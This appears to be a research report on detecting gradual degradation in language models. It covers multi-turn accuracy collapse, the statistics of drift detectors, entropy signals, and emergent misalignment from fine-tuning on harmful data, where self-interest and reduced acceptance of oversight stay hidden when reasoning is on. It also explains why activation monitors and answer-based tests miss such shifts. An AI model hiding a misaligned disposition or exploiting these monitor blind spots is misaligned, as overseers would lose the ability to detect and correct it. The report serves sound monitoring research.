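The three signals predicted final failure no better on the short maths problems. After Şenol controlled for the model, the turn, the information revealed so far and input length, their correlations with final failure were all between −0.05 and 0.02. Consistency could be measured on only 29 of the 48 problems, so a weak link is still possible.

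### A baseline that already contains the fault

Şenol then gave the signals to five standard detectors, including CUSUM and ADWIN. Each detector used the average over the last 20 turns, and its threshold was meant to trigger an alarm in at most 5% of the unchanged dialogues.

With the full conversation history, this calibration failed immediately because accuracy also collapsed in the unchanged dialogues. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold met the 5% target. Detectors using the other signals caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

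A contaminated baseline hides about half of GPT-4o-mini's drop in accuracy. Based on the averages in the first table, its accuracy over the first 20 turns is about 0.34. Against that baseline, the later level of 0.09 is a drop of only 0.25, while the drop from the opening turns is 0.52. Accuracy starts to fall from the first turn, so these conversations have no healthy period from which to take a fixed baseline, unlike the ship motors in Tveten and Stakkeland's data.

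The failure to catch the collapse is therefore weak evidence against the detectors themselves. To test them fairly, Şenol also ran them on the state-summary dialogues, where accuracy stays high and only the scheduled changes in difficulty remain.

### Rules that did not transfer between models

Şenol developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini's state-summary dialogues and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma, using 18 dialogues with a scheduled change and 12 without for each model. A CUSUM on windowed accuracy detected 6 of the 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns. A threshold on coherence fired in 11 of Llama's 18 changed dialogues but also in 6 of its 12 unchanged ones, which is not much better than chance. For Gemma, it fired in 16 of 18 changed dialogues and 3 of 12 unchanged ones. Coherence does seem to respond to difficulty in Gemma, but the 25% false alarm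 rate is five times the target.

The CUSUM did poorly partly because of the monitor's design. The monitor needed 20 turns to fill its window and then skipped the first 20 window averages, so it could not fire before turn 40 at any threshold. That was too late to give early warning of the first scheduled change, which came at turn 34, or of the collapse in the full-history dialogues, which was over by about turn 20.

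Şenol found the problem afterwards and built a second CUSUM that reads the raw values and uses turns 1 to 30 as its baseline. On artificial streams with a shift of 0.5 at turn 31, it nearly always raised an alarm by turn 33, and it did so in 45% of streams with a shift of 0.3. The original monitor caught none of these. On the state-summary dialogues, with thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini, the new CUSUM gave these results:

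| Model | Changes caught from accuracy | Changes caught from coherence | Coherence alarms in unchanged dialogues | Coherence alarm came first | Median timing of coherence alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 5 | 1 turn earlier |
| Llama-3 70B | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 2 | 27 turns later |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 7 | 10 turns later |

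The last two columns include only the dialogues in which both signals raised an alarm, so they are based on very few cases. Still, the one-turn lead in GPT-4o-mini, the model Şenol used to set the thresholds, did not appear in either of the other two models.

The accuracy detector caught far more changes than the original monitor, but its threshold did not carry over either. It raised no alarms in GPT-4o-mini's 12 unchanged dialogues and three in Llama's 12. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms in 12 dialogues would occur about 2% of the time. The detector also needs the correct answers, so an operator could not run it on real conversations.

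This second analysis is entirely post hoc and covers only the scheduled changes. Its 30-turn baseline would contain the whole collapse if the analysis were applied to the full-history dialogues.

### The smallest drop a window can show

Even with a perfect signal, a detector has few answers to measure in one conversation. Şenol derives a limit for the simplest such detector, which applies a fixed threshold to the average over a window.

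Suppose each answer is right with probability $p_0$ before the change and $p_1 = p_0 - \delta$ after it, independently of the others. The window holds $W$ answers from each of $m$ conversations, so $n = mW$. A single answer has standard deviation $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, and the average of $n$ answers has standard deviation $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$. For large enough $n$, the average approximately follows a normal distribution.

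Two conditions fix the result. First, a window from before the change should fall below the threshold $k$ with probability only $\alpha$, which puts the threshold at

$$k = p_0 - z_{1-\alpha}\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z_q$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $q$ of the area below it. Second, a window from after the change should fall below $k$ with probability at least $\beta$, so $k$ has to lie far enough above the new mean:

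$$k \ge p_1 + z_{\beta}\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Substituting the first line into the second and solving for the drop gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

If accuracy starts at 0.8, the window is 20 turns, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection probability is 80%, then $\sigma_0 = 0.4$, $z_{0.95} = 1.645$ and $z_{0.8} = 0.842$. Because $\sigma_1$ depends on the drop $\delta$, one has to try a value of $\delta$ and check it. With $\delta = 0.24$, the new accuracy is 0.56 and $\sigma_1$ is 0.496. The numerator is $0.658 + 0.418 = 1.076$, and dividing by $\sqrt{20} = 4.47$ gives 0.24 again. This detector will miss any smaller drop in a single conversation more than 20% of the time.

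(With only 20 answers the bell curve is a rough guide. The threshold works out at 0.653, so in practice the alarm sounds at 13 or fewer correct answers out of 20. The exact false-alarm rate of that rule is 8.7%, well above the intended 5%.)

The formula is for a single test of the window, but a monitor runs one after every turn, which makes 67 tests from turn 34 to turn 100. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate equally among them keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.075%, which raises $z_{1-\alpha}$ from 1.645 to about 3.18.

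| Conversations pooled | Smallest drop, one look | Smallest drop, 67 looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The right-hand column is somewhat too pessimistic for independent answers. Successive windows share 19 of their 20 answers, so 67 checks give far fewer than 67 separate chances of a false alarm, and the true figure lies between the two columns. Correlation between successive answers has the opposite effect, as it does on control charts, so that only larger drops can be detected.

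The scheduled changes in Şenol's dialogues lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3. Even a monitor that checks only once would need about 110 answers from after the change to catch a drop of 0.1, and the whole conversation has only 100. The monitors missed the collapse with the full history because of the baseline and the choice of signals. Lack of data cannot be the reason, since that drop was 0.5, well above the smallest drop detectable in a single conversation.

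In simulations, the actual detectors performed worse than the formula predicted. They reached 80% detection within 33 turns only for drops of about 0.5 with one conversation, 0.2 with six, and 0.1 with 18. The way Şenol set the thresholds probably explains some of the gap. With 12 unchanged streams, a single false alarm is a rate of 8.3%, so meeting a 5% target requires a threshold at which none of the 12 triggers an alarm.

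### Pooling conversations, and its limits

Pooling means combining readings from many conversations before testing for a change. The smallest detectable drop is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of conversations pooled, so pooling four times as many halves it. Şenol ran a CUSUM on the accuracy of six state-summary dialogues at a time and detected all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma.

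The same test had only two unchanged pools per model, and one of Gemma's raised a false alarm. Two pools are far too few to check a 5% false-alarm rate. If $n$ unchanged streams produce no alarms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 78% for two streams and 22% for 12. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 streams without an alarm, or 354 conversations in pools of six.

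Pooling also assumes that the fault affects the pooled conversations together. If accuracy drops by 0.3 in one conversation out of six, the pooled average drops by only 0.05, half the smallest drop that pooling six conversations can detect. The correct way to line up the readings depends on the fault. Pooling by turn number reveals a loss that depends on the length of the conversation. A bad software update would affect every conversation at the same hour, whatever turn it had reached, so detecting that loss requires pooling by clock time.

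Aligning conversations by turn might also supply the missing baseline. The first five turns of 30 conversations give 150 answers, enough to estimate opening accuracy with a standard error of about 0.04, and later turns could be compared with that estimate. Şenol didn't try this, and it would require a sample of checked answers. Pooling conversations would not correct a signal that moves in the wrong direction, such as stability, which would still have risen when averaged over a thousand conversations.

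### How far the collapse extends to newer models

Şenol, the sole author, did the task audit and calibration alone, but fixed the main analyses before computing their outcomes, published the code, and disclosed the mistakes. These included a faulty implementation of ADWIN that never fired, and correcting it changed no conclusion. The gap between the two versions exceeded 0.5 in every model, so the collapse itself is hard to attribute to choices in the analysis.

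The bigger doubt is about the models, which are small or old by late-2026 standards. Şenol also tried Gemma 4 31B, but it answered even the hardest single questions too well to be calibrated. That result doesn't show how well it would do after 100 turns.

Models trained to reason at length before they answer may do better. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in their own past answers did not affect such models, whereas making an ordinary model larger did not fix the problem. The evidence on GPT-5, released in 2025, is mixed. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 to 59 after the first turn, a larger drop than GPT-4o's. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which asks personal assistants about things from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5's performance was nearly stable, while several smaller open models got much worse. Li and colleagues tested five models,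 including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that doing well on a task given in one message does not predict doing well when the same task is split across several messages.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether seven models kept following an instruction as a dialogue went on. The rate at which models both remembered and applied it ranged from 62% to 100%, depending on the model and the kind of instruction. Restating the instruction recovered up to 24 percentage points, which fits Şenol's finding that a correct summary helps. Some models therefore hold up well on some tasks, and a drop to 10% within 20 turns is probably close to the worst that happens.

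### Would entropy have given a warning?

Şenol did not record token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. From these one can compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

which is zero when the model is certain what comes next and high when many continuations are about equally likely. A model that is losing the thread might become less certain, and then entropy would move when stability and coherence don't.

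The best evidence that fixed-threshold triggers work in conversations comes from *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025). The system averages the entropy of the model's next-token predictions over each reply. When the average rises by more than a fixed threshold from one turn to the next, the model rewrites everything the user has said as a single prompt and starts again. On five kinds of short task, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 44 to 72, close to the 74 it gets when the whole task comes in one message.

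Much of that gain may come from the fresh start rather than from its timing. Khalid and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B by resetting at random or on a fixed schedule. On function-calling tasks, entropy-triggered resets gained 12.5 points with fewer resets, compared with 4.5 for random resets and 8.5 for scheduled ones. This supports using entropy to time resets, though each task had only 50 questions. They report no false-alarm rate, but they set the threshold for this model at the 65th percentile of the entropy jumps seen in calibration, so about a third of those turns would have triggered a reset. That rate is acceptable when an alarm leads to two extra calls to the model, but not when a person has to investigate it.

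ERGO is also designed to detect jumps. It compares each turn's entropy with the previous turn's, which is equivalent to using a moving baseline with a weight of 1, so the gap never exceeds one turn's rise. Without random variation, entropy that rose by 0.02 a turn would never reach even the lowest threshold Khalid and colleagues used, 0.03, although it would rise by 1 over 50 turns. The detector in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which measures how disordered an agent's choice of tools becomes, also requires a spike, to avoid flagging ordinary exploration.

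Several studies find higher entropy where models go wrong. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), passages that contradicted earlier parts of a long story had 12% to 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found entropy spikes where reasoning errors began. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), 72% of the places where an agent's work failed were above the 80th percentile of entropy for that run, compared with 20% of random places. The warning can be too short for a person to act on, though a program could. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) reports that a related measure, the entropy of the model's attention, rose two to four tokens before the reasoning collapsed.

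These results locate an error within a text. Telling a failing conversation from a sound one is harder, and the evidence that it can be done is weaker. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found wrong answers that were long and low in entropy under some agent software, and higher in entropy than correct answers under other software. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports that in coding agents, the relation between entropy and failure reverses between reasoning and acting, so a single average mixes opposite signals. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small models can be almost perfectly certain of every token in a wrong answer. In one example the entropy was zero, yet five samples of the same question gave four different answers. Repeated sampling exposes this kind of uncertainty, but the consistency measure in Şenol's dialogues also compared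 repeated answers, and it fell too late.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of early warning. The study followed five open models through long web-research tasks and expert-level questions, and checked at each stage how well entropy, related measures and the model's own stated confidence predicted whether a run would fail. Halfway through, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, but at the end stated confidence reached 0.85.

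Li, Yu and colleagues also tested fixed cutoffs. Halfway through, flagging every run with a stated confidence below 0.9 caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, the same cutoff caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs failed. They attribute the difference to agents switching from one line of search to another, which makes doubt about the first a poor predictor of the outcome. On command-line tasks, where early actions have lasting effects and agents change course less often, the halfway AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78.

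Şenol's bookkeeping resembles the command-line tasks in that an early error stays in the record. Entropy might therefore work better for bookkeeping than for web research, at least around the first mistake. Once a model has started using a wrong figure, though, its entropy may be as low as before, and nobody has yet measured entropy over a conversation of this kind.

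## Fine-tuned models whose answers change later than their internal states

In Şenol's long conversations, stability and coherence gave no warning because they did not depend on whether the answers were right. Scoring correctness does not always help either, because a model can change internally while its answers stay nearly the same.

When a finished model is fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples, its answers can change later than its internal states. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on insecure code also made models give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how large such a change has to be before a test of the model's answers can detect it.

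### Probes and known doses

Kaplan used 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down access that its task doesn't need, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Another model wrote six versions of each question, giving 180 probes per topic. A third set contained 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A separate language model labelled each reply, and the aligned rate is the share it labelled aligned. Hedged replies counted as not aligned.

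To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on the same 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with subtly harmful answers (the dose) from 0% to 100%. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers immediately.

Kaplan then compared each harmful version with the 0% version, probe by probe, so that differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Comparing with the original model would mix the effect of harmful content with the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can be large. Training on correct advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points when its reasoning was switched off.

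### The null test and the smallest detectable shift

Every model answered each probe twice. Both samples came from the same model, so any measured difference between them was noise. Kaplan ran this null test on 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 combinations, as many as chance would produce.

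The null test comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan points out that the expected difference is zero however biased the judge is. The test therefore measures noise but can't show that the labels are right, and a judge that labeled replies at random would pass it. The known doses are used to check that the measurement moves when the model has changed, which the null test can't show.

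The smallest detectable shift is the one that a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, because the two requirements contribute 1.96 and 0.84. In percentage points:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% dose against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
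| Llama, 0% dose against original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Qwen is easiest to measure with reasoning on, because it then gives the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest probes and its answers vary little. Llama gives the aligned answer about 63% of the time, so detecting a 5-point shift in Llama would take about 140 questions instead of 30. A better judge would barely help, since relabelling the same replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time.

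Many published misalignment rates are below 1%, which makes changes much harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

When a comparison shows no change, Kaplan reports how large a change could have gone undetected. With reasoning on, the 90% confidence interval for Qwen's self-interest shift at the 75% dose runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the largest shift that could have gone undetected is 2.9 points.

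### The same models with reasoning on and off

The first three rows show the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points relative to the 0% version. The last row shows an internal reading of power-seeking, as a share of its shift at the 100% dose.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
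| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers barely changed when up to three-quarters of its training data was harmful. A second version, trained with the same three-quarters share but a different random seed, shifted by 2.3 points, also within the noise. With reasoning off, the same models' answers shifted at much lower harmful shares, in step with the reading of their internal states.

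The 5-point shift at the 25% dose could still be due to chance. Medical questions held out from training give clearer evidence. With reasoning off, the 25% version gave harmful answers to 8% of them and the 75% version to 42%. With reasoning on, the rates were 0% and 2%.

Llama's answers also shifted further with each dose, but Kaplan trained no Llama version between 0% and 75%, so the shape of the early curve is unknown. Kaplan describes both Llama's internal reading and its behaviour as near their full shift at the 75% dose. The internal reading had reached 94% of its full shift, but self-interest had reached only 61% and harmful medical advice about half. Llama's answers may therefore also have lagged somewhat behind its internal state. The size of this lag is uncertain because a second version trained at the 100% dose shifted by only 25 points.

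### How reasoning changes the answers

A small amount of reasoning removes most of the shift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, Qwen's aligned rate without reasoning was 21 points below that of the 0% version. The gap was 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, which was usually cut off before the model had finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced the shift from 23 points to 15, but this result is less certain.

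One possible reason is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so the fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning reactivates the model's original safety training. Kaplan found little sign of harmful intentions behind well-behaved answers. At the 75% dose, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, although Kaplan had checked the labelling model only on answers, not on reasoning.

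Part of the effect is a ceiling, because reasoning raises the aligned rate of every version and leaves less room for differences to show. Comparing odds gives a rough estimate of how much this explains. With reasoning off, the 75% dose lowered the odds of an aligned answer from about 7.2 to 1 to about 1.35 to 1, a factor of 5.3. With reasoning on, the 0% version had odds of about 28 to 1. The same reduction would have lowered its aligned rate by about 12 points, to 84%. The measured drop was 1.2 points, so on this scale the ceiling explains more than half of the gap between the two modes, but not all of it.

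### What a trigger on the answers would catch

Suppose a trigger fires when the aligned rate on self-interest is more than 5 points below that of the 0% version. With reasoning on, it would not fire at the 75% dose but would fire at 90%. With reasoning off, it would fire by 50%. An operator who tested only with reasoning on would see the rate stay flat and then drop, and might look for a sudden cause even though the underlying change was gradual.

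A lower threshold would not solve this. By the square-root rule, resolving a 1.2-point shift with reasoning on would take about 210 questions. But the original model's score varied by up to 3 points between server instances, and asking more questions would not reduce that variation. An accumulating detector would add up the difference between servers along with any real shift, as a CUSUM does when its target is badly set.

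Changing the test works much better. At the 75% dose, the shift is undetectable with reasoning on but grows to 30 points when reasoning is switched off, which even a crude trigger would catch. Some operators also shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model that passed with reasoning on may behave differently in use.

How the monitor handles unfinished replies also matters. In the main experiments, when Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept the answer, the 75% version showed a detectable shift of about 4 points. The change may appear more in the longest reasoning, in which case retrying discards evidence of it.

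A trigger could count unfinished replies. The original Qwen almost never ran out of tokens, while the 0% version did so at least once on 30% of probes and the 100% version on 40%. Such a trigger would detect fine-tuning but would hardly distinguish harmful training from harmless training.

### Why one overall score missed the change

Before the main study, Kaplan used 282 probes to test seven aspects of behaviour, including honesty about errors and resistance to user pressure. Across all seven, the aligned rate of the 100% version differed from that of the 0% version by −2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4). The rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight.

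If the seven aspects counted equally and the other five stayed the same, those two drops would lower the overall score by about 5 points, well within the noise of the preliminary run. Pooling the aspects diluted the change, much as pooling conversations dilutes a fault that appears in only one.

Kaplan chose the two aspects after seeing these results. Because this tends to exaggerate an effect, Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study. The self-interest shift was then 12 points instead of 18. Acceptance of oversight moved by less than 3 points with reasoning on, which was within the noise.

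Separate scores also raise the risk of a false alarm. If seven independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

### Reading a trait from a model's activations

The internal readings come from activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Many traits seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which measure such directions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and takes the difference between the average activations of responses that show the trait and those of responses that don't.

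Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they write five instructions that call for it and five that call for its opposite. They combine each instruction with 30 questions and record the activations at one layer just before the model replies. With $\bar{h}^+$ and $\bar{h}^-$ as the averages of the 150 recordings on each side, the trait direction is

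$$d = \frac{\bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-}{\lVert \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^- \rVert}$$

They compute these directions once, from the model before fine-tuning. At each checkpoint $k$ (a saved copy of the model during training), they run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations to get $\bar{h}^{(k)}$. The reading is the distance moved along the trait direction since the start:

$$\Delta s^{(k)} = \left(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\right)\cdot d$$

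The baseline $\bar{h}^{(0)}$ stays fixed. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings. This prediction is also a learned score with a fixed threshold, and an alarm goes off when it exceeds 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor on four training datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A monitor based on a single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 64 safe ones.

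### How early the internal readings move

In four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the monitor fired before the measured rate of misaligned answers passed 6%. It fired at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints 10 steps apart. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a screen that takes little computation and helps developers decide when to run a full behavioural test.

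This timing partly results from the design. The random forest learns to predict the current rate of misaligned answers, so a perfect forest would fire exactly when that rate passes 6%. A lower alarm threshold would give earlier warning but more false alarms. The measured rate is also rough, because it comes from at most 72 answers per checkpoint. One more misaligned answer can raise it from 5.6% to 6.9%, so a lead of one checkpoint means little.

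None of these four models reasons before it answers. Their results match Kaplan's for Qwen with reasoning off, where answers and internal readings moved together. So the large gap in Qwen with reasoning on comes mostly from the answers changing late.

Researchers at OpenAI found a clearer gap in GPT-4o between the change in internal states and the later change in answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into many individual features. One feature responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero when subtly wrong health advice made up 25% of the data, or when insecure code made up 75%.

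The grader in that study counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers to 44 prompts, so it may have missed milder changes at 5%. The researchers also chose the feature because it controlled a kind of misalignment they already knew about. An operator looking for an unknown problem would not know which feature to watch.

### Internal readings need their own threshold

Harmless training also moves the internal readings. In Qwen, training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as adding harmful answers did, yet the model's answers about self-interest became no less aligned. A fixed threshold on the raw reading would therefore either fire on the harmless version or have to be set so high that it missed much of the harmful change. Kaplan avoids this by subtracting the 0% version's reading, which requires a second training run on clean data.

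Random variation between training runs also limits how low the threshold can be set. Repeating the 100% fine-tune with a different seed changed the power-seeking reading by 16% of its full shift, so the 20% shift at the 25% dose is barely above the noise. Harmlessness gave a stronger early signal. It had moved 54% of its full shift at that dose, and the difference between seeds was only 2%.

Combining several traits helps separate harmful from harmless movement. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous and on benign answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, the benign training moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. Distance alone was a poor guide in longer runs, and a trigger on the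 size of the movement along its main direction flagged about 69% of the checkpoints in a long benign run.

The alarm threshold often fails to carry over to a new setting. The random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints when applied without adjustment to the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, and nine after it was refitted on that model's data. Even rewording the instructions that define the traits raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8%, while the AUROC hardly changed.

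The monitor also failed when the model was already misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not restore reliable detection. In that case, the baseline already contains the fault, as in Şenol's conversations.

### From doses to gradual change over time

Each of Kaplan's versions is a separate model trained from the same starting point, so the dose at which the answers change is not a point in time and does not give a detection delay. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) provides some evidence on timing, from models followed during 40 steps of training on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any misaligned answers appeared. Answers can therefore change late in training as well as at high doses, but because this result concerns learning the task, it does not show when internal trait readings would have moved.

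The pace also depends on the training method. Nghiem and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the readings shifted over about 60 steps. When they trained all the weights, the readings shifted fully within 10 steps. A monitor that checks every 10 steps would record a gradual change in the first case and a single jump in the second.

All of these researchers caused the change on purpose, with training data they knew to be bad. Kaplan used small models and, at most doses, a single training run. Kaplan notes that Chua and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on harmful advice and found misaligned answers with reasoning turned on, which agrees with the result at the 100% dose. Chua and colleagues did not test intermediate doses, so it is unknown whether a larger model's answers would stay flat for as long. Nghiem and colleagues leave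 open whether their readings would work for habits a model learns from reward training.

Taking internal readings requires running the model and recording its activations. API customers cannot do this, but they may be able to switch the model's reasoning off. For Qwen, testing with reasoning off revealed much of what the internal readings did.

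## Two periods of degraded Claude responses that evaluations missed

Kaplan knew how much harmful data each model had received, but the operator of a live assistant learns of a fault only from its effects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two periods in which Claude gave worse answers for weeks, one in August and September 2025 and one in March and April 2026. Both times, users complained before the company's evaluations found the cause. The accounts are unusually detailed, but they come from the company whose monitoring failed, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

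### August to September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude. On 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% of the model's requests, started going to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

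The other two bugs came with software updates in late August. A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should be rare, so a Thai greeting could appear in an English answer. A rewrite of the code that picks the next token exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

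| Fault | Start | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Rare tokens | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
| Dropped tokens | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

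All three faults were sudden. Nothing suggests that the servers receiving misrouted requests got worse over time, but the share of traffic they handled grew. Average quality across all Sonnet 4 requests would therefore have shown a tiny drop on 5 August and a larger decline from 29 August. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes the bugs as undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at peak. That is true, but the share was close to 0.8% for the first 24 days, and Anthropic began deploying the fix six days after the load-balancing change.

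Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports were frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation. Reports spiked on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect this with what looked like an ordinary load-balancing change.

Some users could notice the fault more easily than anyone watching the average over all traffic. Routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. The fault could therefore affect most of a user's session while barely changing the average. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

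Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations did not capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random inconsistency. Anthropic concludes that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

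At least one fault was discovered faster. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, quoted a status notice in which Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. The dates match those of the rare-token fault, whose symptoms anyone could recognise in a single answer. But the fault continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days.

### How an average dilutes a fault

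Anthropic has not published success rates for the affected requests, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose Claude normally succeeds on 80% of requests, and an affected request has a 60% chance of success. If a share $f$ of requests is affected, the average falls by $0.2f$. The sample-size formula from Şenol's conversations then gives the number of graded requests needed for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate:

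| Requests tested | Share affected | Drop in the average | Graded requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, early August | 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 390,000 |
| All traffic, worst hour | 16% | 3.2 points | about 970 |
| Faulty server group alone | 100% | 20 points | about 25 |

These figures assume that the fault does not change the scatter of the results. Allowing for the larger scatter raises the last two figures to about 1,000 and 29. The figures also assume that the operator knows the normal rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from an equally large sample, both samples must be twice the size shown.

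The number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the square of the affected share. Between early August and the worst hour, the share rose by a factor of 20, so the number needed fell by a factor of 400.

Suppose the operator graded 1,000 requests a day in early August. The standard error of each day's average would be about 1.3 points, eight times the drop. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would fire on 6.4% of days with the fault present. Combining results over many days would help eventually, but collecting 390,000 graded requests at this pace would take more than a year, and the fault lasted a month.

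Testing only the faulty servers removes the dilution, but the operator doesn't know in advance which ones are faulty. The operator can instead test every group of servers separately. Suppose there are 125 groups, each handling 0.8% of the traffic, and one is faulty. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across 125 tests requires grading about 70 requests per group, or 8,800 in all. The test on the average needs about 44 times as many.

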